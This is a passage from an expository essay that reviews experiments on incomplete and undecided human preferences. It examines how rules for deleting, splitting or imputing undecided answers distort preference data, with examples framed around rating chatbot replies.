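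When forced to choose, people also reversed 14% of the strict preferences they had stated in the freer format. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals reveal incompleteness that people don't notice in themselves. If every reversal counts, 98% of participants had incomplete preferences. In support, they show that the gambles on which many people reversed were also the ones on which many others said they didn't know, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 for the two reference gambles.

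The 98% is not very informative, because one reversal is enough to put a person in this group. Someone with complete preferences who had a 6% chance of slipping on each of 48 comparisons would have a 95% chance of at least one reversal. The correlation is more interesting, but error could also explain it. People who make random errors reverse most often when two gambles are nearly equally good for them, and these may also be the gambles on which others say they don't know. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that they can't separate incompleteness from random choice in these data.

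They conclude that incompleteness was uncommon in these simple decisions, so forced choices are "likely to approximate underlying tastes relatively well". They expect more inconsistency when the options are more complex. A gamble in this experiment consisted of two amounts of money, and a rater comparing two pages of text has far more to weigh.

### Putting off the choice

A person who can't rank two options might also pay to choose later. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues tested this with real goods in *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022). In two laboratory experiments, participants saw every possible set of two to five headsets from a group of five models. The headsets cost about the same but had different strengths. For example, one came from a little-known brand but was wireless. Some participants had to choose a headset from every set, while others could also answer "I'm not choosing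 now".

At the end, the computer picked one set for each participant, who then had to make a final choice from it. One participant in four won the headset they chose. In the second experiment, each participant started with £8. Winners lost 50 pence if they had originally deferred on the selected set, and £6 if they had originally chosen a headset from it and then switched to a different one.

According to Nielsen and Rigotti's summary, 35% of participants who could defer did so. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that people who were free to defer generally made more consistent choices than people who had to choose. For most of those who deferred, a model with incomplete but transitive preferences explained their behaviour better than utility maximization did. In this model, people choose an option only if they find it at least as good as every other option in the set, and otherwise defer.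 A rater who followed this model would defer when offered A+ and B, whereas the rater in the earlier table would accept either.

Still, someone with complete preferences could have good reasons to defer. She would expect to save money by paying 50 pence to defer if she thought there was more than a one in twelve chance that she would later pay £6 to switch. In the first experiment, participants could also try on the headsets before the final choice, so deferring gave them a chance to learn more. Deferring also saved effort. A participant in the second experiment who deferred at every set would have had to think about only one set in the end, at an average cost of 12.5 pence.

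Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that deferral alone can't identify incomplete preferences. Their questionnaire on indecisiveness provides some further evidence. Participants who deferred scored higher on it than those who never did, and among participants who had to choose, the indecisive ones were more likely to be inconsistent. Laziness doesn't explain the second result very well, since these participants couldn't skip a question, but a general dislike of making decisions might explain both results.

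They also found some evidence that people who had to choose became more consistent as the experiment went on. Some preferences may therefore be incomplete only until people have thought about the options for a while. Or people may have settled on a rule for answering, such as always favouring the well-known brand. Raters who work through hundreds of pairs of replies could do the same, and their later answers would then make their preferences seem firmer than they are.

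### Choosing more than one option

Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let participants select as many options as they liked from each set, which comes closer to the data that Eliaz and Ok's method requires. Participants saw 50 sets of two, three or four options, and each option was a pair of gift cards worth £20 in total.

The payment rule discouraged participants from selecting options they didn't want. At the end, the computer picked one of the sets. A participant who had selected only some of the options in that set made a final choice from it, and lost money if she chose one she hadn't selected before. A participant who had selected all of them received one at random, so selecting every option was risky for anyone who thought some were worse than others.

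When offered two options, participants selected both 16% of the time. The choices of 100 out of 138 participants came reasonably close to utility maximization, and 83% of those 100 were indifferent between at least two options according to the preferences that best fitted their choices. This standard was generous, since Gerasimou allowed up to 15 of a person's 50 choices to conflict with the fitted preferences. Selecting both options also doesn't prove indifference, because someone who couldn't rank two pairs of gift cards might have been content to leave the choice to chance.

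To separate these cases, Gerasimou ran another treatment in which people could avoid or delay the choice at a small expected cost. Indifferent participants could select both options, while undecided ones could hold off. An early version of the study, *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (2021), covered 282 participants across both treatments. In the abstract of the 2026 article, Gerasimou reports that utility maximization best explained 33% of participants and incomplete preferences best explained 22%. Many in the second group showed both indifference and indecisiveness, in the distinct patterns that the theory predicts. None of the models explained the remaining 45% or so well, so it is hard to tell whether their preferences were complete.

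### When "indifferent" can't mean indifferent

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, tested whether preferences are complete using a button that mentioned only indifference. Participants could win €15 by drawing a ball of their chosen colour, red or black, from one of two urns, each holding 100 balls. Nobody in the room knew the mixture in urn B. Participants knew the mixture in urn A, which changed from all red to all black over 21 questions, five balls at a time. For each question, they could choose urn A, urn B, or "I am indifferent between the two urns", in which case a fair random device chose for them.

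This is a small-improvement test repeated many times. If a participant who bets on red is indifferent between urn B and an urn A with 45 red balls, she should prefer an urn A with 50 red balls to urn B, because the extra red balls improve her chance of winning. Indifference can therefore be the true answer to at most one of the 21 questions, but about half of the participants gave that answer more than once.

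Participants may have pressed the middle button more than once because they made mistakes or didn't care about a difference of five balls. Cettolin and Riedl tested this by replacing the unknown urn with a fixed sum of money, and participants then hardly ever pressed the button more than once. They evidently cared about five balls when the alternative was easy to evaluate. This is evidence against random mistakes and against a fixed threshold like the one in Luce's coffee example, but it doesn't rule out a threshold that grows when the options become harder to compare.

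This result should worry developers who offer raters a "tie" button, because many participants pressed a button labelled "indifferent" even though they couldn't have been indifferent every time they pressed it.

Another possible explanation is that participants disliked the unknown odds of urn B and wanted the random device to choose because a mixture of the two urns is less exposed to those odds than urn B is. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) therefore claim only that about half of the participants in this experiment behaved in a way that conflicts with complete preferences combined with an assumption called Certainty Independence. Under this assumption, mixing two options with the same sure prospect doesn't change which of the two a person prefers, which rules out some forms of hedging.

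Cettolin and Riedl also ran a new experiment to separate hedging from incompleteness. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) reports that they measured how much people would pay for the random device. Someone who wants to hedge should be willing to pay something, while someone who can't rank the options has no such reason to pay. According to Nielsen and Rigotti's summary, some people randomized because of incomplete preferences and others because they liked to randomize.

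### Ruling out a wish to randomize

Halevy and colleagues designed an experiment to test a wide range of theories in which people have complete preferences but like to hedge. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw two shapes and could bet on which was larger. A correct bet could win them 30 Canadian dollars. Since everyone prefers more money to less, any incompleteness must come from imprecise beliefs about the shapes, not from tastes.

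Participants answered three questions in each round. They chose a bet on the left shape, a bet on the right shape, or a random mixture of the two. They also compared each bet with lotteries that had known chances of winning, and could mark a range of chances. If the computer then drew a lottery with a chance above the range, they received the lottery, and if it was below the range, they received the bet. If it was within the range, they were equally likely to receive either.

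Suppose someone marks the range from 45% to 55% for both bets. Halevy and colleagues prove that no one with complete preferences would do this if she prefers a higher known chance of winning and meets two weak conditions. One is a limited form of transitivity. The other, convexity, means that if two options are each at least as good as a third, so is any mixture of them. The reasoning for this example goes as follows:

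- At a known chance of 55%, she would rather mix the left bet equally with the lottery than simply take the lottery. If her preferences are complete, the mixture must be at least as good for her as a 55% chance.
- For the same reason, an equal mixture of the right bet and the lottery must be at least as good as a 55% chance.
- By convexity, an equal mixture of these two mixtures must also be at least as good as a 55% chance.
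- In this combined mixture, the two bets have equal weight, and exactly one of them wins. Together they give her a 50% chance, whichever shape is larger.
- Her total chance is therefore $\tfrac12 \times 0.50 + \tfrac12 \times 0.55 = 0.525$. A 52.5% chance would have to be at least as good for her as a 55% chance, which is absurd.

More generally, let $u_L$ and $u_R$ be the upper ends of the ranges for the left and right bets. Complete and convex preferences require that

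$$\frac12\left(\frac{u_L + u_R}{2} + \frac12\right) \ge \min\{u_L, u_R\}.$$

A person with incomplete preferences can break this rule without absurdity. She chooses the mixture because she can't rank the bet and the lottery and so leaves the decision to chance, not because she finds the mixture at least as good as the lottery.

The 218 participants, all students, often behaved as the standard theory of complete preferences predicts. In 53% of rounds, their answers fitted a single probability for each shape. They marked at least one range in 41% of rounds, and in 43% of these, or about one in six of all rounds, their answers conflicted with complete and convex preferences. Most participants (73%) gave conflicting answers at least once, and 42% did so in three or more rounds.

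The experiment also shows that people randomize for different reasons. When participants mixed the two bets, their answers were consistent with indifference in 32% of cases and could be due to hedging in another 38%. The remaining 30% didn't fit complete and convex preferences. Halevy and colleagues regard this 30% as a lower bound on incompleteness, because people with incomplete preferences can happen to give answers that fit a complete ordering. But the 30% also includes any answers that conflict with complete and convex preferences by mistake, so it is a lower bound only if there are few such mistakes.

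A comparison between squares and rectangles is especially relevant to long replies. Participants saw a pair of squares and a pair of rectangles with essentially the same areas. They could compare the squares by the length of one side, but had to consider both height and width for the rectangles. They picked the larger shape about equally often, 58% of the time for squares and 55% for rectangles. However, they expressed indifference, with a 50% chance for each shape, in half of the answers about squares and only 18% of those about rectangles. They marked a range in 32% of answers about squares and 54% of those about rectangles, and their answers about rectangles also conflicted with complete and convex preferences more often.

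So people can be equally accurate on two tasks but hesitate for different reasons. Developers might treat two sets of replies as near-ties because raters agree only slightly more often than chance on both. But if the replies in one set differ on several dimensions, more of the raters' hesitation on that set may be due to incomparability. The comparison with the rectangles is limited, because there may be no correct choice between two replies, as there was between the rectangles.

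Halevy and colleagues also compared their data with Bewley's theory of imprecise beliefs. Someone who thinks the left shape has between a 40% and a 70% chance of being larger should think the right one has between a 30% and a 60% chance. The four ends of the two ranges then average exactly 50%, however wide the ranges are. When participants marked a range, this average fell between 49% and 51% in just over half of the rounds. This is useful support because many answers had the form that a theory of incomplete preferences predicts, rather than merely failing to fit the alternatives. Halevy and colleagues are cautious about this result because they hadn't designed the experiment to test Bewley's theory.

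### Error and effort

Random error is the hardest alternative to exclude, because enough of it could produce almost any pattern. In Halevy and colleagues' data, the rule above failed by an average of 14 percentage points among rounds with a range, which is too large for an occasional slip of the slider. Conflicts were only slightly less common among participants who did well on a quiz about the instructions, 63% of whom made choices that conflicted with complete and convex preferences at least once. Together with Cettolin and Riedl's comparison between the unknown urn and a sure payment, these results suggest that uniform carelessness doesn't fully explain how people choose when comparisons are hard. Much of the evidence would still fit errors that grow when options are hard to compare.

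In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, "I don't know" was the slowest kind of answer, averaging 10.5 seconds compared with 8.8 for a strict preference, although the difference fell just short of conventional statistical significance. This suggests that people didn't choose it to save effort, since they would then have chosen it quickly. Halevy and colleagues' participants had to spend at least 45 seconds on every round, so they gained little by hurrying. Their median response time was 39.6 seconds for answers that conflicted with complete and convex preferences, against 34.6 for those that didn't. Some of that difference may be the time it takes to set both ends of a range. Effort is a more serious worry in the headset experiments, where people could defer for a few pence. Paid raters who receive a fixed amount per comparison would have the same temptation if a form let them skip hard pairs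 without reading them.

Estimates of how many people have incomplete preferences also depend heavily on the method. Nielsen and Rigotti mention an experiment from the 1980s in which about 10% of people were undecided; if they said "I do not know", the experimenter chose for them. In another, by Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015), 87% said at some point that they weren't sure, but the payment rule gave them no strict incentive to report this accurately. In experiments that let people randomize, between 50% and 75% did so in a way that fits imprecise preferences. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that randomizing may be more common because people also do it for other reasons, or because they can do it without knowing that their preferences are incomplete.

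Most of these figures count anyone who was undecided at least once, so they tend to rise with the number of questions. For a preference dataset, the share of comparisons affected is more useful. It was about 3% for simple gambles and about one in six for the shapes, though the shapes figure counts conflicts with complete preferences rather than statements of indecision. We can't infer from either figure what the share would be for pairs of replies from a language model. Developers could find out by giving some of their raters separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't compare", and by having them compare both a reply (A) and a slightly improved version of it (A+) with another reply (B). If raters who call A and B equally good also call A+ and B equally good, they are using the tie button for something other than ties.

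## Deleting undecided answers or splitting them in half

Developers who collect undecided answers still have to turn them into votes or training labels. The two simplest rules are to delete each undecided answer or to count it as half a vote for each option. Statisticians used both long before language models existed. The thesis *Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments* notes that judges often can't express a real preference between two items. Some methods of the time didn't let judges declare a tie, and others ignored ties or divided them between the two items, equally or at random.

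### What each rule assumes

Suppose we want to know what share of people would pick A over B if all of them had to choose. Let $d$ be the share who give an undecided answer, $p$ the share of the decided people who pick A, and $q$ the share of the undecided people who would pick A if they had to. The share we want is

$$(1-d)\,p + d\,q.$$

Deletion leaves only the decided people, so it gives $p$, which is too high by $d(p-q)$. Half-vote coding gives $(1-d)\,p + \tfrac12 d$, which is too high by $d(\tfrac12-q)$. A negative error means the estimate is too low. If anyone is undecided, deletion is therefore correct only if the undecided people would have split the same way as the decided ones, and half-vote coding only if they would have split evenly.

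If 56 of 100 raters choose A, 14 choose B and 30 are undecided, A's share is 80% when the undecided answers are deleted and 71% when they are split in half. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's score is 1.39 points higher than B's after deletion and 0.90 points higher after splitting. Quirk's, a trade magazine for market researchers, describes another rule, which splits "no preference" answers in proportion to everyone else's votes. This gives the same share as deletion but makes the sample look larger than it is, because the 30 undecided raters are counted as if they had voted.

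Deleting undecided answers or counting each as half a vote for both options keeps the same option ahead as among decided people, since half-votes add equally to both sides. But that option may not win when everyone has to choose. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a survey in which X beats Y by 10 votes to 6 under forced choice. When voters may also say they are undecided, X gets 4 votes, Y gets 5, and 7 voters are undecided, so Y wins under either rule. The same 16 people could produce both results if six of the seven undecided voters lean towards X.

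### A test with kidney patients

McElfresh and colleagues tested both assumptions in a pilot study about a hypothetical kidney transplant. Participants saw the age, alcohol consumption and number of dependent children of two patients who needed the same kidney. One group of 62 people could choose either patient or answer "flip a coin", while another group of 60 had to choose a patient. (An appendix gives the groups as 60 and 59, but the vote counts match 62 and 60.) Both groups answered the same 15 questions, and on each question the same patient, whom I'll call the majority patient, got more votes in both groups.

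The group with the coin gave 581 answers for the majority patients, 74 for the minority patients, and 275 for the coin.

| | Majority votes | Minority votes | Majority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin allowed, after deletion | 581 | 74 | 88.7% |
| Coin allowed, with half-votes | 718.5 | 211.5 | 77.3% |
| Forced choice | 751 | 149 | 83.4% |

Deletion overstated the majority's share by about five percentage points, and half-vote coding understated it by about six. If the two groups are comparable, 83.4% of the first group's 930 answers, or about 776, would have been for the majority patients. That is 195 more than the group gave, so its 275 undecided answers would have split about 71 to 29, which is less lopsided than the decided answers but far from even.

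Statistical tests rejected both assumptions at the 1% level. However, the tests treated all answers as independent. Each person gave 15 answers, and someone who dislikes deciding who gets a kidney might flip the coin every time. If the 1,555 votes in the test of deletion carried as much information as 650 independent ones, the result would not be significant even at the 5% level. The evidence against half-vote coding is somewhat stronger. The 71% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, even if all the answers were independent.

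The pooled figures also hide large differences between questions. These are the two questions with the lowest and highest implied shares:

| | Second question | Tenth question |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, minority and coin answers | 48, 2, 12 | 22, 5, 35 |
| Majority share after deletion | 96% | 81% |
| Majority share with half-votes | 87% | 64% |
| Majority share under forced choice | 83% | 90% |
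| Implied majority share of the undecided answers | 31% | 97% |

Both rules overstated the majority's share on the second question and understated it on the tenth. With about 60 people in each group, most of these gaps could be due to chance, but the 26-point error from half-vote coding on the tenth question is too large to be. The right split probably varies from one pair to another, so developers can't fix the problem by splitting all undecided answers 71 to 29.

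The tenth question also raises doubts about using forced choices as the standard. More than half of the people who could flip a coin did so, yet 90% of those who had to choose picked the same patient. McElfresh and colleagues describe a similar pattern for two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. When people had to choose, an overwhelming majority gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most preferred the coin when it was available. Those who preferred the coin probably noticed the difference and thought it too small to decide who gets a kidney. McElfresh and colleagues suggest that forced choice may therefore be biased against people who drink more than average.

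In such a case, half-vote coding predicts forced choices poorly but records well what people want, which is for each patient to have a 50% chance. Deletion keeps only the answers of people who were willing to choose between patients on the basis of one drink. The pilot is also less informative about chatbot replies, because a rater who can't rank replies A and B has no obvious reason to think that a lottery between them would be fair.

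### Why people flipped the coin

In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues compared several explanations of indecision. Each participant saw 40 pairs of patients with randomly generated features. Excluding people who failed attention checks left 132 who could flip a coin and 132 who had to choose a patient. The analysis also left out 26 people in the first group who never used the coin.

Each explanation is a model with a utility function $u$ and a threshold $\lambda$. In the simplest model, people flip the coin when the two patients have similar utilities. The possible answers to a choice between patients $i$ and $j$ have the scores

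$$S_i = u(i)-u(j), \qquad S_j = u(j)-u(i), \qquad S_{\text{coin}} = \lambda,$$

and the probability of each answer is proportional to $e^{S}$. With $\lambda = 1$, a participant flips the coin 58% of the time if the patients have equal utilities, but only 12% of the time if their utilities differ by 3. Other models make people flip when both patients are very deserving, when neither is, or when each is better in a different respect. One model even makes them flip when the utilities are far apart.

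The models also cover people who have to choose, where someone who would have flipped the coin either reconsiders until she settles on a patient or picks one at random. If she reconsiders, these choices split between the patients in the same proportions as her decided ones, as deletion assumes. If she picks at random, they split evenly, as half-vote coding assumes.

McElfresh and colleagues fitted each model to half of a person's answers and tested it on the other half. The table shows how many participants each model predicted best.

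| Model | Coin allowed (106 people) | Forced choice (132 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Flips when utilities are close | 29 | 26 |
| Flips when utilities are far apart | 11 | 31 |
| Flips when both utilities are high | 22 | 1 |
| Flips when both utilities are low | 8 | 1 |
| Flips when each patient is better in some respect | 0 | 2 |
| Standard logit model | 5 | 4 |
| Random answers | 1 | 6 |
| Small neural network | 30 | 61 |

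Half-vote coding makes the most sense for the first model, since it gives similar scores to patients with similar utilities. That model was best for only 29 of the 106 people who used the coin. Under the model in which both patients are very deserving, someone may flip even though she values one patient much more than the other, and a half-vote would hide that difference.

The differences in fit are too small to show why any particular person flipped the coin. For the median participant in the coin group, the model with two deserving patients gave the actual answers a geometric mean probability of about 44%. The model with close utilities gave them 43% and the standard logit model 41%, while guessing would give 33%. The neural network did slightly worse than guessing for the median participant, although it was the best model for 30 people. The model in which people hesitate over very unequal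 patients also did suspiciously well under forced choice. McElfresh and colleagues call this surprising and acknowledge that their modelling assumptions may be wrong.

The model in which each patient is better in some respect comes closest to incomparability, and it wasn't the best model for anyone in the coin group. This isn't strong evidence against incomparability, because the model is extreme in scoring each patient only by the feature on which that patient compares worst with the other, however large the advantages on other features. Allowing each person several utility functions would be more flexible, but every model gave each person a single way of valuing patients. McElfresh and colleagues call the preferences "complete" simply because everyone gives exactly one of the three answers.

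They also assumed that utility is a weighted sum of the three features. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about similar kidney decisions. Half of them used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Six lacked confidence in their decisions, and some said more information about the patients might change their minds. Four changed their opinions during the interview. So some coin flips may have come from missing information or unfinished thinking, and others from a sense of fairness or a wish to avoid responsibility. Deletion and half-vote coding don't distinguish between these reasons.

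Deletion is easier to defend when people know about it in advance, as in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, where participants chose which questions the algorithm would skip. Otherwise, deletion gives more influence to people who are rarely undecided. In the pilot, a participant who never flipped the coin contributed 15 votes after deletion, and one who flipped it ten times contributed five.

### Deleting choices that contradict each other

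Forced-choice data contain no undecided answers to delete, but researchers sometimes delete choices that contradict other choices. *Determining All Maximal Data Subsets Consistent with Revealed Preference* (Houtman and Maks, 1985) introduced a well-known method for this. The data were records of what consumers bought in different periods at different prices. A cycle occurs if the records imply that a consumer preferred one purchase to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. The method finds the smallest number of records that must be deleted to remove every cycle. Economists also use that number to measure how inconsistent someone's choices are.

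Suppose our rater can't rank reply A or its corrected version A+ against reply B, but must choose between each pair. She picks A+ over A because she prefers it, but she picks A over B, and later B over A+, for no particular reason. Her choices form a cycle, and deleting any one of them removes it.

| Choice deleted | Ranking that remains |
|---|---|
| A over B | B, A+, A |
| B over A+ | A+, A, B |
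| A+ over A | A, B, A+ |

All three deletions are equally small, so the method gives no reason to choose one over another. The first two keep the rater's only real preference, but each adds an arbitrary position for B. The third deletes that preference and ranks the reply with the arithmetic error above the corrected one.

Dean (2015) points out in *Testing for Rationality* that the largest consistent set of choices may not be unique. The method also does not account for how serious each contradiction is, and finding the smallest deletion can take too long when there are many choices. Dean describes an alternative by Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, which finds the smallest number of preference orderings that together explain every choice. Two orderings explain all of our rater's choices, so none have to be deleted. One ranks both versions of A above B, and the other ranks B above both. These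 orderings match her two utility functions from earlier.

Cycles like this one should be common if people can't compare some options. Suppose the rater always picks A+ over A, but picks at random whenever B is involved. One time in four, she will pick A over B and B over A+, which completes the cycle. An indifferent rater who made no errors would never produce such a cycle. Over five separate sets of these three choices, the rater with incomplete preferences has a 76% chance of producing at least one cycle, and over ten sets she has a 94% chance.

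Costa-Gomes and colleagues quote a remark from 1957 by Luce and Howard Raiffa that people often choose intransitively when they force themselves to choose between incomparable options. Their headset experiments provide some evidence for this. Among participants who had to choose, 57% made no contradictory choices, compared with 71% of those who could defer. The difference was concentrated among people who scored high on the questionnaire about indecisiveness:

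| Share of participants with no contradictory choices | Had to choose | Could defer |
|---|---|---|
| Least indecisive third | 70% | 72% |
| Most indecisive third | 47% | 78% |

But people who defer make fewer choices, so they have fewer chances to contradict themselves. To adjust for this, Costa-Gomes and colleagues simulated people choosing at random from the same sets of headsets and subtracted the share who looked consistent by chance. This reduced the overall gap from 14 percentage points to 4. They made this adjustment only for all participants together, so the gap among indecisive people may also be smaller than it looks.

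The number of choices that seem mistaken also depends on which preferences the researchers allow. Costa-Gomes and colleagues extended Houtman and Maks's method to include deferrals. Participants who could defer made an average of 4.84 decisions out of 26 that didn't fit complete preferences, and 2.00 that didn't fit a model in which people defer because their preferences are incomplete. Many of the apparent errors under complete preferences were deferrals that the second model predicts. Gerasimou also extended the method to people who can select several options or none.

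### Deleting respondents

Some researchers delete all of a person's answers if enough of them look irrational. Health economists have debated this practice in discrete choice experiments, surveys in which people choose repeatedly between options such as two treatments with different costs and benefits. Lancsar and Louviere (2006), in *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*, discuss two common grounds for deletion: the respondent picked an option that offers less of something good, or seemed to decide by a single feature.

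Lancsar and Louviere argue that some seemingly irrational answers express valid preferences, though they don't claim that all of them are rational. Deleting such answers can therefore bias the sample and leave less data for estimating what people want. They add that models with a random element in utility may accommodate these answers without deletion. In *Rationalising the 'irrational'*, Ryan, Watson and Entwistle asked people to think aloud while answering a choice survey, and found that some who failed the usual rationality tests had sensible reasons for their choices.

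There is at least as much reason for caution when a contradiction comes from incomparability, because the question format helped to cause it. A strict consistency filter would exclude many raters who answer honestly and pick at random only when they can't rank two replies, but it would keep a rater who always picks the longer reply, since her choices never contradict each other. The remaining data would make the original group's preferences look firmer than they were.

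Asking the same question twice has a similar problem. A rater who changes her answer may have been careless, or she may have had no preference either time. *Testing preference axioms in discrete choice experiments* (Hougaard, Tjur and Østerdal, 2006) criticises studies that test completeness and transitivity without saying which model of preferences they are testing. A model that allows for random error or incomplete preferences predicts some changed answers.

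Excluding raters for inattention is still justified when they fail a comparison that any attentive person could make. *Indecision Modeling* used such checks in its second study, asking participants to give a kidney either to a patient who had already died or to a 30-year-old with two dependents who drank very little. Choosing the dead patient isn't a sign of incomplete preferences, because no plausible weighting of the three features would support it. A similar check for raters of chatbot replies could include one reply that answers a different question.

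Many health surveys include a dominance test, in which one option is at least as good as the other in every respect and better in at least one. *Assessing Rationality in Discrete Choice Experiments in Health* (2018) notes that researchers often use such tests to check whether participants choose rationally. These tests suit raters with incomplete preferences, since all of a rater's utility functions should agree on the answer. But the difference has to be obvious, and the rater has to see it as an improvement. A rater who picks A over A+ may have read both replies carefully but still missed the arithmetic error. A participant in a health survey may reject a cheaper treatment because she takes the low price as a sign of poor quality.

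Researchers can also compare a person's answers with random ones instead of excluding everyone who contradicts herself. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded some people for other reasons, such as failing a quiz on the instructions, but excluded people for inconsistency only if their choices were about as inconsistent as those of simulated people choosing at random. This lenient rule removed five people across the two headset experiments, two of whom had been forced to choose. In the supplement to the article, Costa-Gomes and colleagues put these five back, along with 58 people who had deferred even when only one headset was on offer. The average number of direct reversals under forced choice then rises from 3.63 to 4.14, entirely because of the two forced-choice participants who had chosen almost at random.

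The people who failed the test were probably careless, but someone who found all five headsets incomparable and picked at random would have failed it too. To tell the two apart, researchers need to include some easy comparisons among the hard ones. A careless rater should make mistakes on both kinds, while a rater with incomplete preferences should answer the easy ones correctly and contradict herself only on the hard ones.

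## Turning a partial ordering into a complete one

Developers can fill in, or impute, a preference when a rater is undecided, instead of deleting her answer or splitting it in half. If they do this for every pair she couldn't rank, her partial ordering becomes a complete one.

The Polish mathematician Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that every partial ordering has a completion, a complete ordering that keeps all the original preferences. For a finite set of replies, we can build one by taking two replies that the rater can't rank, putting either one above the other, and adding whatever preferences transitivity then requires. This can't contradict any of her existing preferences, because it would do so only if she had already ranked the two replies the other way round. We repeat this until no incomparable pairs are left.

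Our rater prefers A+ to A and can't rank B against either. If we start by putting B above A+, transitivity also puts B above A, and the ordering is complete. If we start by putting B above A, we still have to decide between A+ and B. This procedure works whichever way we decide, so it gives no reason to choose one completion over another. It also works for every partial ordering, so being able to complete the rater's ordering isn't evidence that the rater has a hidden ranking.

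### Five completions of three replies

A completion may contain ties. Nishimura and Ok (2023), in *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations*, require only that it preserve the person's strict preferences and any ties she already has. By this definition, our rater's ordering has five completions. Three are strict, meaning that they rank every pair she left unranked:

- B, then A+, then A
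- A+, then B, then A
- A+, then A, then B

The other two contain a tie:

- A+ and B tied, then A
- A+, then A and B tied

Half-vote coding doesn't produce any of these completions, because it records B as tied with both A+ and A. Transitivity would then make A+ and A equal, although the rater prefers A+. Developers who want a completion can keep at most one of the two ties. If they keep the tie with A+, they must add a strict preference for B over A. If they keep the tie with A, they must add one for A+ over B.

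The number of completions grows quickly. Nishimura and Ok give an example with three ranked options and one that is incomparable to all of them, which has seven completions. The growth is much faster when there are several incomparable options. Suppose that the rater prefers A+ to A and can't rank any other pair:

| Other replies besides A+ and A | Strict completions | All completions, including those with ties |
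|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 12 | 31 |
| 3 | 60 | 233 |
| 5 | 2,520 | 21,305 |
| 8 | 1,814,400 | 47,580,151 |

These figures are for one person. If each of 100 raters has only three strict completions, the dataset has $3^{100}$ completions, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$. Developers can easily find one, but they need a reason to choose it over the others.

### Random choice and averages

The result of choosing at random depends on what is chosen, so the method isn't neutral. If developers flip one coin for A+ against B and another for A against B, they will create a cycle one time in four, as we saw with forced choices. They can avoid this by picking one of the three strict completions at random. But two of the three put A+ above B, and two put B above A. If 300 raters had this partial ordering, the dataset would then record about 200 of them as preferring A+ to B, although none of them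 does.

To split both pairs evenly without creating cycles, developers would have to rank B first half the time and last half the time. The rater's two utility functions give these same orderings, with $u_2$ ranking B first and $u_1$ ranking it last.

Another option is to average each reply's position over the strict completions:

| Completion | Position of A+ | Position of B | Position of A |
|---|---|---|---|
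| B first | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B second | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B third | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 1.33 | 2 | 2.67 |

The result is A+, then B, then A. Bradley–Terry scores fitted to half-votes would give the same order. The rater said she couldn't rank B against either A+ or A, but averaging places B between them.

Averages also depend on which other replies are in the dataset. Suppose someone adds two further improvements of A, each better than the last, and the rater can't rank B against those either. There are now five replies and five strict completions. B's average position is always the middle one, however many versions of A there are, so it is now 3. The average for A+ is 3.6, so B has moved above A+, although neither reply has changed and the rater still can't rank them.

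### The nearest complete ordering

Looking for the completion that changes the rater's preferences least doesn't help developers choose one. The standard measure of distance between two preference relations counts the ordered pairs $(x, y)$ for which $x \succsim y$ holds in one relation but not in the other. Nishimura and Ok point out that, by this measure, every strict completion is equally close to the original and no complete ordering is closer.

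They propose measuring the distance between two orderings by comparing the choices each allows. Like Eliaz and Ok, they assume that a person will accept any option in a set unless she prefers another one in it. For each possible set, they count the options she would accept under one ordering but not the other, then add up the counts. Given only A and B, our rater would accept either. If B ties with A+ and ranks above A, she would accept only B from that pair, but her choices from every other set stay the same, so this completion has a distance of 1 from her original ordering. Tying B with A gives a distance of 2, and each strict completion has a distance of 3.

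The nearest complete ordering puts A+ and B level, with A below them. This reasonably summarizes which replies she would accept when choosing from all three, but it includes a preference for B over A that she doesn't have. Adding replies also changes the result. If A++ joins the dataset and she can't rank B against it, the nearest ordering puts B level with A++ and above A+, and B rises again with each further improvement to A.

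Nishimura and Ok also apply their measure to options marked on two criteria, where a person prefers one option to another only if it is at least as good on both and better on one. If every combination of marks is available, the nearest complete ordering ranks options by the sum of their two marks. Our replies were marked for financial advice and for help with reflection, and their totals are 12 for A+, 11 for A and 10 for B. Choosing the nearest complete ordering therefore puts B last when every possible combination of marks is included, but tied for first when only the three replies are. Adding the marks also gives both criteria equal weight, which the rater never agreed to.

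A less contentious use of the measure is to quantify indecisiveness. Nishimura and Ok suggest doing this with the distance between someone's preferences and the nearest complete ordering.

### Assuming the best or the worst

Some rules place each option as high or as low as the person's preferences allow. *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures* (2017), a study of admissions to higher education in France, calls these optimistic and pessimistic reasoning. For our rater, optimistic reasoning ties B with A+, and pessimistic reasoning ties B with A. The study also notes that treating two options as equal constrains the result more than treating them as incomparable, and that the two approaches generally lead to different rankings.

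Economists have a more elaborate version of pessimism for people with imprecise beliefs. If the user who was thinking about changing jobs is cautious, he values the risky job at 37, the bottom of its range, and keeps the steady job, which he values at 50. Itzhak Gilboa and colleagues gave axioms for this kind of rule in 2010. They distinguished an incomplete ranking, made up of the preferences a person could convince others are right, from the complete ranking she uses when she has to decide. If the incomplete ranking doesn't place an uncertain option above a certain one, the complete ranking places the certain one higher. Cautious expected utility is a related rule for people with imprecise tastes. For each of the person's utility functions, it finds the sure amount of money that is as good as the gamble, then values the gamble at the lowest of these amounts.

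Applying caution to chatbot replies is harder, because there is no sure amount of money to compare them with. We could judge each reply by the lower of its two utilities, which are 4.8 for A+, 4.5 for A and 3.8 for B. That puts B last. But the scale of a utility function is arbitrary, so halving all the values of $u_2$ wouldn't change the rater's preferences. The lower utilities would then be 2.4 for A+, 2.25 for A and 3.1 for B, which puts B first. So the ranking depends on the scale the developers chose.

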